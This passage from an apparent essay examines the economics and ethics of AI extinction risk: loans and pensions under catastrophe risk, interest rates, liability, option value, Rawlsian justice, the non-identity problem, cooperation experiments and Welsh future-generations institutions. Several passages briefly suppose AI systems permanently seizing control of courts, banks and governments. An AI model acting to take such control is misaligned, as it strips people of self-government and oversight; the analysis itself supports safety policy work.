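An equal yearly payment gives the young more in total, since £5,000 a year adds up to £300,000 for someone with 60 years left to live and £75,000 for someone with 15. But a fixed payment would shrink relative to average income in a fast-growing economy. If it equals a quarter of average income today and the economy grows by 10 percent a year, it will be worth 1.4 percent of average income in thirty years. A government can avoid this by linking the payment to income from capital.

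Equal stakes in a public fund would grow automatically with the capital stock. Imas thinks people should not be able to sell such stakes, and so do Growiec and colleagues. Otherwise some people would lose them through bad luck, bad decisions or fraud, and ownership would become concentrated again. But a 25-year-old then couldn't use the stake to pay for training or a home. If heirs could inherit the stakes, children of small families would end up with more than others. The fund could instead take back each stake when its owner dies and give it to a newborn child.

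Grants at birth would come too late for the people most likely to lose first. A grant of £10,000 to a baby born in 2027 would be worth about £24,000 at eighteen if it earned 5 percent a year, or £56,000 if AI raised the return to 10 percent. Someone who is twenty in 2027 would get nothing, although they might be looking for a first job just as AI takes over junior work. Dividends from a new fund would also be small at first unless the government started it with a large stake. People now in their teens and twenties would therefore need direct payments or subsidised training in the meantime, which a tax on existing capital could fund.

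## Testing whether loans and compensation work for an irreversible catastrophe

A government can compensate a worker for lost wages because the worker is still alive to receive the money. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so its victims could not be compensated. The lack of survivors is a weaker objection to pensions and loans.

### Pensions in a world that might end

Samuelson's consumption loan collapses if everyone knows which generation will be the last, but nobody knows when humanity will end. Take the earlier example of workers who produce 80 units of food when young and grow 20 when old, and suppose that with probability q, extinction kills everyone before they retire. Extra food in old age is worth four times as much to them as extra food now, if they live to eat it. Giving up a unit now to get one back later is therefore worthwhile as long as

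4 × (1 − q) > 1,

which means any q below 75 percent. If a period lasts thirty years, that is a hazard of up to 4.6 percent a year.

No generation has a reason to refuse first, because each faces the same chance that another will follow. The danger only makes the scheme smaller, lowering the best contribution from 30 units to about 23 if the hazard is 1 percent a year. A one-time launch at a known date would end the scheme only if the workers of that time put the risk above 75 percent. They would then refuse to contribute, and so would earlier workers who saw this coming. All this assumes that extinction kills workers and retired people together. If births stopped instead, the last workers would grow old with nobody to feed them.

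A lender can treat the risk of extinction like any other chance of dying before she spends her savings. If she would otherwise want 3 percent a year on a thirty-year loan, a 4 percent chance of extinction during the loan would raise that to about 3.14 percent. She would probably ask for more to accept a 4 percent chance of ordinary default, because after a default she would still be alive and need the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that extinction sets the return on both shares and bonds to −100 percent, so she cannot protect herself by moving her savings and can only spend them sooner.

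### Charging later people for protection, and paying them for risk

Suppose the United States borrows $100 billion for thirty years at 3 percent and spends it on making a launch safer, which cuts the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 percent. It must repay $243 billion. Suppose also that the loan displaces other investment, so later people bear the cost.

In the reverse case, people alive today hurry the launch for their own benefit, which raises the risk from 4 to 5 percent. They compensate future generations with a $100 billion fund, which grows to $243 billion.

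| Out of 100 equally likely futures | Borrow to lower the risk | Raise the risk and leave a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which later people exist | 96 | 95 |
| What happens in those futures | They repay $243 billion | They receive $243 billion |
| The one future that the decision changes | Later people exist and can repay | Nobody exists to receive the fund |

The loan works because if the protection fails, nobody is left to owe anything. If L is the total value of later Americans' lives to them, the loan is worth it for them when 0.96 × (L − $243 billion) is more than 0.95 × L, or when L is above $23.3 trillion. For a population of 340 million, that is about $69,000 each, far below Jones's $10 million per life. At $10 million, the loan would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

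That calculation counts coming into existence as a gain. Someone with a person-affecting view would reject it for the unborn, and add that in 95 of the 96 futures the people repaying the loan would have existed anyway. The case for the loan is much stronger for today's children, because a ten-year-old who pays the tax at forty is paying for protection that improved her own chance of reaching forty.

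The fund reaches later people only in futures where the catastrophe doesn't happen. Whether it counts as compensation depends on whether its fairness is judged before or after the launch. Before the launch, a large enough payment in the good futures could make up for the greater chance of having no future at all. If each life is valued at $10 million, the fund would have to pay out about $36 trillion for one percentage point of risk, so people would have to set aside $15 trillion now, nearly half of a year's US GDP. After the launch, the payment compensates nobody, because its recipients escaped the harm and the people it was meant for are dead or were never born.

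Workers in dangerous jobs receive compensation in advance, as higher wages they can spend before any accident. Living people could likewise agree to face a launch in return for money beforehand, roughly $100,000 each for one percentage point of risk by Jones's figures. The unborn cannot be paid in advance or agree to a price. Judging fairness beforehand therefore means imagining what they would accept, and people who want to launch can easily imagine a low price.

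The loan can also look unfair afterwards, because in most futures later taxpayers will have paid for protection against a catastrophe that never happened. The same is true of fire insurance, and few people think they were cheated because their house didn't burn down.

### What extinction risk does to interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that a widespread belief in transformative AI would make such loans more expensive. People who expect to be rich or to die soon have little reason to save, so lenders would demand higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). They apply the Ramsey rule, δ + μg, to market rates and count the yearly risk of extinction as part of δ, people's impatience. With δ at 1 percent and μ at 1, the real rate is 2 percent if consumption growth, g, is 1 percent, and 31 percent if AI raises growth to 30 percent. A version with overlapping generations gives the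 same link between growth and interest rates.

The 31 percent figure applies if the boom is certain. A one-time probability P of extinction adds −ln(1 − P)/T to the yearly rate on a loan of T years. A 10 percent probability therefore adds 0.35 percentage points on a thirty-year bond and about one point on a ten-year bond. A 10 percent chance of a boom so large that an extra dollar would be almost worthless has the same effect, since bondholders again care only about the other 90 percent of cases. So long-term rates could stay quite low even if investors took both possibilities seriously.

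Reasonable evidence links real interest rates to expected growth. Using inflation-linked bonds from several countries, Chow and colleagues find that real ten-year rates are about 0.6 percentage points higher when forecasters expect growth to be one percentage point higher. But expected growth accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and a tenth or less of the changes in them.

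Most of the evidence on how people respond to the prospect of death concerns their own deaths. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people expected others to outlive them, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to how people would respond to the prospect of extinction. Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison. Among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where they thought nuclear war more likely. Chow and colleagues report the opposite for the United States, but they may have reversed the result, since one of the studies they cite is called *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

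Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection. If AI keeps inventing new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment for ageing, money could stay valuable to them however rich they become, so they would still save and interest rates might not rise. Rates also might not rise if people cared only about how much they consume compared with others. Neither exception applies to extinction. Rates could also rise because households compete to own more when AI arrives, as in Maresca's model.

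Bond markets have not reacted to AI news as the simple theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on US government bonds fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, each release lowered either expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by nearly three percentage points, which is hard to believe.

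Andrews and Farboodi discuss more plausible explanations. AI may enrich shareholders while people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Wealthy people may also save much of what they gain. Lustig's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that good news about AI makes the US government more likely to repay its debts. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

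Real rates have nevertheless risen a lot. The market report *US-Anleihen* (2026) puts the thirty-year US real yield at 3.19 percent in late November 2026 and the ten-year yield at 2.78 percent, about a percentage point higher than a year earlier. In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues took low long-term rates to mean either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were wrong. Investors interviewed for Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) mainly blame the recent rise on heavy borrowing by governments and by AI companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August. The Dallas Fed (2026) reports estimates that AI borrowing could add about an eighth as much long-term debt to the market this year as the US Treasury does. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases*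 (2026) shows jumps in real rates after new tariffs and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Given these other explanations, it would be a mistake to read the rise as a sudden fear of extinction.

A government that borrows $100 at 3.19 percent owes $257 in thirty years, compared with $181 at the 2 percent rate in OMB's guidance. A 5 percent chance of extinction would account for only 0.17 percentage points of the interest rate. The companies building advanced AI may therefore be raising the price of a safety loan more through their borrowing than through the danger they create.

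Officials should also be careful about using a market rate to discount the benefits of such a programme. If the rate already includes the risk of extinction, using it treats that risk as fixed, although the programme is meant to reduce it.

### Insurance, experience and lawsuits

Most of the ordinary ways societies cope with risk fail when a single danger threatens the whole world. Insurance depends on most people being safe when a few are not. If 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the owners can expect about ten fires a year and cover them by paying $300 each. Extinction would hit everyone at once, so no insurer or foreign government would be left to pay. Growiec and Prettner cite the economist Arthur Robson's result that evolution favours risks that strike individuals separately over equally large ones that strike everybody together. Shares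 in AI companies don't help either, because they protect only people who survive. In Chen's model, the extra price investors pay for them as insurance therefore shrinks as extinction becomes more likely.

Airlines became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash. People can learn much less from one AI launch. Suppose they think it equally likely that a launch carries no risk of catastrophe and that it carries a 10 percent risk. If they launch and survive, the probability that it was dangerous falls only from 50 to 47 percent, and they learn this too late to change the decision. Growiec and Prettner also note that people easily dismiss dangers that have never happened, a habit no record of past extinctions can correct. Weaker systems and near misses can still provide evidence if people assume that stronger systems fail in similar ways.

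Legal liability normally makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. But if a company caused extinction, no court would be left to make it pay. Liability also weakens well short of extinction, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Fines for near misses would preserve some of the incentive because they could still be collected.

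A government could instead charge for the risk in advance. If each American life is valued at $10 million, a developer should pay $34 billion to launch a system that adds a thousandth of a percentage point of extinction risk. But someone has to estimate that risk, and the developer may know more about it than the regulator. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that taxes on expected harm fall short because developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are, and a regulator cannot see what each believes. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. This would protect against extinction only if the trial itself were safe.

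### The value of keeping a choice open

Learning beforehand becomes more valuable if nobody can repair the damage or pay for it afterwards. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step. For example, a town that leaves a forest standing can still cut it down next year, but it can't undo the cutting. The extra value of a choice that leaves people free to act on what they learn is called option value.

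Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an AI system is perfectly safe and a 20 percent chance that launching it carries a 50 percent risk of extinction. Launching now would then carry a 10 percent risk of extinction. A one-year test would show which kind of system it is, and if it is dangerous, five more years of work would make it safe. Testing first would therefore remove the risk. Comparing launching now only with never launching would overlook this option. The option would have no value if the test revealed nothing and the system could not be improved.

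The usual reply is that deaths during a delay are irreversible too, since a person who dies this year will miss a launch next year. The table shows people's chances of living to see a successful launch in this example. It uses the earlier death rates and assumes they rise by 10% with each year of age.

| Age | Launch now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | over 99% |
| 70 | 90% | 96% |
| 80 | 90% | 89% |
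| 90 | 90% | 74% |

The reply is correct for the very old and the gravely ill, but the argument still applies to everyone else. People also lose the option to wait if a rival launches first. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should now build the capacity to deal with AI, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about it. That would keep more choices open later and, unlike a delay, need not deprive anyone of a treatment.

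### Slower adoption of faster technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply a similar idea to the spread of AI through an economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. As time passes without one, people become more confident that none will come. With equal starting quality, a sector should switch once

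N − O > pλk × [O/(ρ − g) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technology, and G and g are the two growth rates. p is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is its yearly hazard if it is coming, and k is the chance that the sector gets stuck. D is the damage as a multiple of the sector's new output, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the output gained now. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck times what the sector would lose from then on.

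In their example, ρ is 4 percent, g is 2 percent, λ is 0.05 and k is one half. Suppose the damage in a sector would be twice its output and the new technology already produces 20 percent more than the old one. The sector should switch once p is below 5.9 percent if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, or below 1.2 percent if it grows at 3.8 percent. If p starts at 20 percent and the two technologies start at equal quality, this sector should wait about 29 years at the slower growth rate and 37 at the faster one. The whole economy takes about 40 years to switch at the slower rate and almost 60 at the faster one.

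Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's power. The gap between the discount rate ρ and the growth rate G also shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes permanent damage weigh seven times as much relative to present output. The model stops working if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it cannot be used to decide how to respond to growth of 10 or 30 percent a year. If the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

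In the model, companies switch technologies too early because they ignore some of the harm to others, and a tax can correct this. If the damage would be four times a sector's output and its firms would bear half of it, the tax on the slower-growing technology would start at 71 percent of output. Acemoglu and Lensman prefer taxing firms before a disaster rather than after, partly because firms doubt that a government would impose the later tax once it could no longer change anyone's choice of technology. If officials cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

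The long waits depend on people learning just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) replies that many harms appear only when people use a technology. Suppose full use for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 5, and the next period counts 0.9 times as much. If people can reverse their decision, his model implies that they should adopt fully as long as the chance of harm is below 32 percent (after correcting a sign in the draft's formula). If they can't, they should adopt fully only below 12 percent, adopt at half scale at 20 percent, and not adopt at all above about 23 percent. So a limited trial can be justified even when the harm is irreversible. That reasoning suits disinformation or job losses, but with extinction, as in Pitsuwan's irreversible case,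 people would discover the harm only by suffering it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model also leaves out deaths caused by delay. Its single household lives for ever and loses only output while it waits, whereas most people now over fifty would die before a forty-year transition ended. One partial answer, drawn from the model, is to let the safest sectors adopt the technology first. If medical AI is relatively harmless, patients need not wait until AI is safe in weapons or power grids. But if a cure for ageing requires the same superintelligent system that might kill everyone, delaying that system would also delay the cure.

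### When the victims survive

Some permanent disasters would leave people alive to compensate. For example, AI systems might permanently take over the important decisions, or an accident might leave the economy much poorer for centuries. But the people who caused the harm might have died long before their victims could claim compensation, and their companies might no longer exist.

Loans for protection also become riskier for the people who repay them. If $100 billion of safety spending fails to prevent a permanent loss of control, the victims still owe $243 billion, whereas nobody would owe anything after an extinction. A government could avoid this by issuing catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. With a 4 percent risk of disaster, lenders would want to be repaid at least $253 billion if it doesn't happen.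 They would probably want more, because unlike in an extinction, they or their heirs would still be alive and need the money.

Compensation could reach these victims if somebody set the money aside in time. Many governments make mining companies deposit the cost of restoring the land before they start to dig, so that the money is there even if the company goes bankrupt. AI companies could make similar deposits before a dangerous launch. But if an accident permanently cost Americans a fifth of their present GDP, replacing the loss would take about $6 trillion a year. At a return of 3 percent, that would require a fund of more than $200 trillion, almost seven years of GDP. The fund might also lose much of its value in the same disaster.

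Money would also be a poor substitute for self-government. If AI systems controlled the courts and banks, the victims might be unable to collect it.

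## Acting for people who cannot bargain

People born in 2090 cannot put pressure on people alive now, as workers can by striking, lenders by refusing to lend and injured patients by suing. Any protection they get therefore depends on what living people choose to do. Philosophers disagree about whether the living owe them this protection as a matter of justice or only of kindness.

### Justice as a bargain

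David Hume argued in 1751 that rules of justice make sense only in certain circumstances. Goods must be scarce, though not hopelessly so, and people must be neither perfectly generous nor perfectly selfish. He also imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently but would not owe them justice. The unborn are in an even weaker position because, unlike these creatures, they cannot plead with us.

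David Gauthier developed a similar idea into a full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are the limits self-interested people would accept because each does better with them. Suppose a safety measure costs one town 10 and is worth 50 to its neighbour. The neighbour could pay 30 for it, and each would gain 20. If the people who benefit live a century later, they can offer nothing and can't retaliate if the town refuses. The town then has no reason to make a deal, and on this theory it does no wrong by refusing.

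The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that power over other generations runs almost entirely forwards in time, so future people can never gain the means to bargain with us. According to the philosopher Tim Meijers, it is also hard to include future generations in theories that base justice on shared coercive institutions or a common culture. Broome and Foley's climate plan gets around future people's inability to pay by letting living people keep some of what they would have left behind, but people in 2090 cannot insist that we use the plan.

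### Obligations passed down a chain

Gauthier replied that generations overlap. Everyone deals with both older and younger people, so the old can owe something to the young, who will owe something to people not yet born. If the young will need the next generation's support when they are old, or if they love their children, harming that generation also harms the young.

Evidence that such chains work through self-interest alone is limited. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) describes an experiment by Freitas-Groff and colleagues in which overlap between generations helped people to cooperate. They did so through a mixture of altruism, concern for others and some expectation of being repaid.

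Launching an AI system that might kill everyone at once would endanger today's children, to whom adults already have duties. Those duties alone are a reason for caution. But they cover only what the children themselves could lose, so they justify about as much caution as living people would want for their own sake.

A chain of obligations protects distant people only if each generation can still correct what the last one did, so it fails if the danger comes late and cannot be fixed by then. Imagine a system that cures diseases for ninety years and then destroys civilisation because of a flaw nobody can repair. Today's adults and nearly all of today's children benefit, so the children have little to complain about. When they grow old, they will owe something to the young people of that time, but they will be unable to fix the flaw.

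### Choosing without knowing one's generation

John Rawls tried to remove bargaining power from the theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. When the rules concern different generations, they also don't know which generation they belong to, though they know they all belong to the same one.

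This raised a difficulty, because nothing that people behind the veil agree to can change what earlier generations saved, so they seem to have no reason to save for later ones. Rawls first assumed that they care about their descendants. He later dropped this assumption and had them choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed too.

The result is Rawls's "just savings principle", under which a poor society must save until it can support just institutions, such as fair courts and secure basic liberties. After that, it must preserve those institutions but need not make later people ever richer, though he also thought each generation should leave at least the equivalent of what it received.

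Under this principle, a rich democracy has no reason of justice to gamble on AI to make its descendants richer. It has a strong reason to avoid a launch that might permanently put AI systems in charge of courts and governments, because those institutions would be at stake. The principle does not specify how small that risk must be for a launch to be acceptable.

Extinction is harder to judge behind the veil, because the answer depends on whether the people choosing can be sure that they exist. In a simple example, there are ten generations of equal size that do not overlap, and a life is worth 1 without advanced AI and 1.2 with it. A hurried launch gives the first generation the benefit but carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone at the start. Waiting until the first generation has died lowers the risk to 2 percent, and a catastrophe would then mean that nobody else is born.

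| Average value of a life to someone behind the veil | Hurried launch | Delayed launch |
|---|---|---|
| They certainly exist, in one of the ten generations | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| They may turn out never to exist, which counts as zero | 1.08 | 1.16 |

In the first row, anyone in a later generation knows that the launch went well, so the risk of extinction counts only for the first generation, and the hurried launch comes out slightly ahead. In the second row, the risk counts for all ten generations, and waiting is clearly better. But the second row counts never existing as a loss. Rawls never argued for that, and it opens the veil to the usual objections to impersonal views.

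The parties to Rawls's social contract usually guard against the worst position instead of maximising the average. Here the worst position is being killed by a rushed launch of transformative AI, so they would wait. This reasoning protects later generations only because the launch would also kill people alive now. It would not protect them if the danger were that everyone lived out a comfortable life and had no children.

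### Rights, and the problem of who will exist

Another approach is to say that future people have rights. Some philosophers reject this because they think a right belongs only to someone who can enforce or waive it. On the rival "interest theory", a right protects something important to a person, whether or not that person can demand it. People in 2090 will need food and safety, and what we do now can deprive them of both. We can violate the rights they will have then even if they don't exist yet, just as someone who buries a bomb under a school wrongs the pupils it injures a century later.

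The more serious difficulty is the non-identity problem, which affects almost any complaint someone in 2090 might make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community can conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the choice also affects who is born, so after two centuries, none of the people alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the choice was not worse for any of them.

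Who is born depends even on decisions much smaller than launching transformative AI. The European Commission estimated in 2014 that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist without it.

The argument for excusing a reckless launch runs as follows:

1. A choice wrongs future people only if it is worse for at least one of them.
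2. Almost nobody born long after the launch would have existed if people had acted more carefully.
3. Even if the launch goes badly, those people's lives are worth living.
4. So the launch wrongs none of them.

Future people may have no complaint even about the risk. Suppose a launch carries a 10 percent chance of leaving the world permanently poor, and it does. A woman born in 2100 objects that the people who launched it gambled with her prospects. They can answer that without the launch she would never have been born, so she would have had no prospects at all. She could not have benefited from a successful launch either, because other people would have been born instead of her.

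The reply closest to the idea of individual rights rejects the first step. On a "threshold" account of harm, we can wrong a person by bringing her into existence in a condition below what anyone is owed, for example without enough food or basic freedoms. We don't need to compare her life with one she could never have had. She may be glad to be alive and still have a legitimate complaint, much as someone conceived because of a crime can be glad to exist and still condemn the crime.

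How much the threshold account protects people from AI depends on where the threshold lies. It easily covers an accident that leaves people hungry. It covers people who live comfortably but under the permanent control of AI systems only if self-government is among the things they are owed. Rawls's emphasis on just institutions is a good reason to think it is. But the account gives no grounds for objecting to a launch that leaves people well above the minimum but much worse off than the different people who would have lived after a careful launch.

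Parfit thought it makes no moral difference whether a choice affects who will exist. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same disability in the same number of children. One treats babies already in the womb. The other has women delay conception until a condition clears up, so different, healthy children are born. If there is money for only one, Parfit saw no reason to prefer the first. On this view, which many people share, safety work is just as valuable if it helps children conceived after the launch as if it helps those conceived before it. But the view requires us to count benefits without asking who receives them. In its simplest form, this leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

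Another reply appeals to probability. Before the decision, any particular person is almost certain never to exist, whichever option people choose. The careful option gives each possible person a similarly tiny chance of existing, but with a better life. This answers the woman's opponents on their own terms, although it requires us to give weight to the prospects of people who will mostly never exist. The threshold reply requires weaker assumptions, and it seems enough to show that a launch that risks serious deprivation is wrong.

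### When nobody is left to complain

None of this explains what is wrong with extinction beyond the deaths of those alive at the time. Extinction would leave nobody to fall below the threshold, and few philosophers think that merely possible people have a right to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory based on rights and thresholds may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one.

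Some philosophers look for a reason to care about future generations in the lives of people who already exist. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on others coming after us. Someone working on a cure for cancer, or restoring an old library, would find the work much less worthwhile if they knew humanity was about to end. This seems true, but it explains the harm of expecting extinction better than the harm of extinction itself, because an AI catastrophe could come without warning, before anyone found their work less worthwhile.

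Catriona McKinnon's account fits a gamble better. She argues that creating a way for humanity to go extinct undermines the security people need to live lives they value, even if the extinction never happens. On this view, the wrong occurs when someone creates the danger, and everyone alive can complain about it. Another argument rests on respect for what earlier people built and for projects that living people hope others will continue. Deliberately destroying the conditions these depend on would wrong the people who created them, although future people would benefit most from preserving them.

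Both arguments give living people grounds to object to a reckless launch. But unlike an impersonal view, they do not imply that the loss grows with the number of people who might have lived, so they do not support the enormous sacrifices that such a view can require.

### Games with people who come later

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested in 2014 how willing people are to protect their successors. They used a game played by groups of five, called generations. Each generation started with a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the generation took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next one; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another. The players were Americans recruited online, who received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more.

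Purely selfish players would take 20 units each, since nobody who came later could reward or punish them. Although 68 percent of players took 10 or fewer, the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool, and none did by the fourth generation.

If each of five people independently holds back with a probability of 68 percent, all five do so only 15 percent of the time. A few groups preserved the pool because some members took less than their share, but one or two greedy players were usually enough to ruin it.

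In another version, everyone proposed an amount and each player received the median proposal, so three restrained players could overrule two greedy ones. If 68 percent of players had held back, as before, a group would have had a restrained majority 81 percent of the time. But the share rose to 88 percent, perhaps because people no longer feared that others would waste their sacrifice. At that rate a restrained majority is 99 percent likely, and all 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

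The vote had to apply to everyone to work. When Hauser and colleagues had three players follow the median vote and let the other two take what they liked, pools survived significantly less often than when the vote bound all five. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 percent of pools were still full after 15 generations, compared with 84 percent when all five were bound.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) made the game somewhat more like facing a danger of unknown size. The limit was 40 units, but some groups knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without a vote, groups stayed within the limit 17 percent of the time when they knew it and 23 percent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. With a vote, the figures were 88 and 85 percent.

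Uncertainty about the limit did more damage when Balmford and colleagues regrouped the players' decisions in simulations. Voting groups stayed within the limit 90 percent of the time when they knew it and 78 percent when they did not. A ruined pool never recovers, so every generation has to stay within the limit. At those rates, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is about 36 percent with a known limit and 9 percent with an unknown one.

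### Giving someone the part of the future

Japanese researchers have tried a different remedy. In Future Design, a programme associated with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, some people take the part of an "imaginary future generation" and argue on its behalf. In a 2017 laboratory version, groups of three chose between two sums of money, the larger of which reduced what the next group could earn. In ordinary groups, 28 percent of participants chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 60 percent in groups where one member spoke for those who came later.

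The researchers have also worked with local governments. In the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local policy as themselves while others imagined living there in 2060. The second group tended to favour more ambitious long-term plans. We can't tell from a workshop whether residents would keep paying for those plans, and some participants may simply have said what they thought the organisers wanted to hear.

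### From a dollar to a launch

These games resemble a one-time AI risk more than they may seem to, because a single generation can permanently destroy the pool, even though it is renewable. They also show that widespread goodwill doesn't help much if any one player can cause the loss. Even if five AI developers each independently had an 88 percent chance of holding back, all five would do so only 53 percent of the time. An agreement that leaves two of the five free to continue resembles the partial vote.

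The game is a poor guide in other ways too. Its players could ruin the pool without suffering for it, but people who launch a deadly AI system would die too, so they may be more cautious. On the other hand, giving up half a dollar is much easier than giving up a possible cure, so a dying person who voted for restraint in the game might still vote for faster AI development. The harm in the game was also certain once a group went over the limit, while AI developers can tell themselves that the catastrophe probably won't happen.

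Most importantly, the next generation in the game always existed. If the pool was empty, five real people read that earlier players had left them nothing. No experiment can include people who never exist, so we can learn little from the results about how much anyone would sacrifice to prevent extinction for its own sake.

Voting worked because most voters were willing to give something up. The selfish voters in Pitsuwan's model would gain less from the same rule. Real democracies also usually elect representatives instead of deciding by median vote, and Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which electing representatives led to less cooperation.

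### What official guardians have done

Wales has gone furthest in giving the unborn a permanent representative. Under a 2015 law, its public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews what they do. The commissioner can make recommendations but can't veto a decision.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales says in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that the office has helped to change policy on schools, transport, river pollution and coal mining. Others can use the law too, as a seaweed farm did when it successfully appealed against a short-term licence. But the official auditors warned that the law had failed to bring about change across the whole system, and the present commissioner, Derek Walker, said he was frustrated with progress, according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns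 commissioner*.

Walker has taken up AI twice. In 2025 he asked the Welsh Government to set up a commission on how AI would affect public services, jobs and digital infrastructure. The Welsh Government replied "Not applicable" in *Annex 1* (2026), because ministers already had an advisory group and ethical guidelines for public bodies.

In November 2026 the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales called for a pause in approving AI data centres until there was national guidance. Stephen Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that he was concerned about water, energy, the climate and nearby communities. The government replied that it was developing a planning policy and would publish an update setting out the main principles by the end of the year. Shipton reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*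 that on 2 December the government announced talks with an investor about an energy park and data centre at a former coal mine.

These are reasonable things for a Welsh official to work on, and Walker says that Wales cannot determine the global direction of AI. But his demands were about the effects of buildings, and would do little to prevent a catastrophe caused by a system trained in California or Beijing.

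Governments at the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The declaration is not legally binding, and the follow-up has so far consisted mostly of more statements. In June 2026 the General Assembly declared a decade for "strengthening peace" for future generations. Qazinform's *UNGA declares 2027-2036 Int'l Decade for Strengthening Peace* describes aims such as dialogue and considering future people's needs in policy. The Welsh office says that the UN has also proposed a special envoy for future generations.

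The UN's main action on AI came from another part of the same Pact, the Global Digital Compact. In 2025, it led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. Both could benefit future people, but neither exists specifically to represent them.

Some parliaments have committees for the future. Finland's dates from 1993, and in *Future generations don't have a vote*, Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, says he wants the Welsh parliament to copy it. The Finnish committee studies technology, including AI, and questioned a language model at a hearing in 2021. It can inform other politicians early, which matters when a technology moves quickly, but it can't stop a company from releasing a system.

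Courts can force governments to act. In 1993, the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of generations not yet born. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, which threatened the future freedom of the young people who had sued. In 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The UN General Assembly endorsed the opinion in May 2026, according to Geo News' *UN adopts historic climate accountability resolution, paving way for climate justice* (2026). Neither the opinion nor the endorsement is binding in itself.

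None of these cases was about AI, but the German one suggests how an AI case might succeed. The young people who brought it were alive, so the court did not have to decide whether the unborn have rights of their own, and the non-identity problem did not arise. A ten-year-old could argue that a government that allows a reckless launch fails to protect her life. But she would need to win before the launch, and constitutional cases often take years.

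Officials appointed to represent future generations also depend on the support of current politicians. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one term. Hungary reduced its independent ombudsman for future generations to a deputy within a larger office.

### Whose values a guardian expresses

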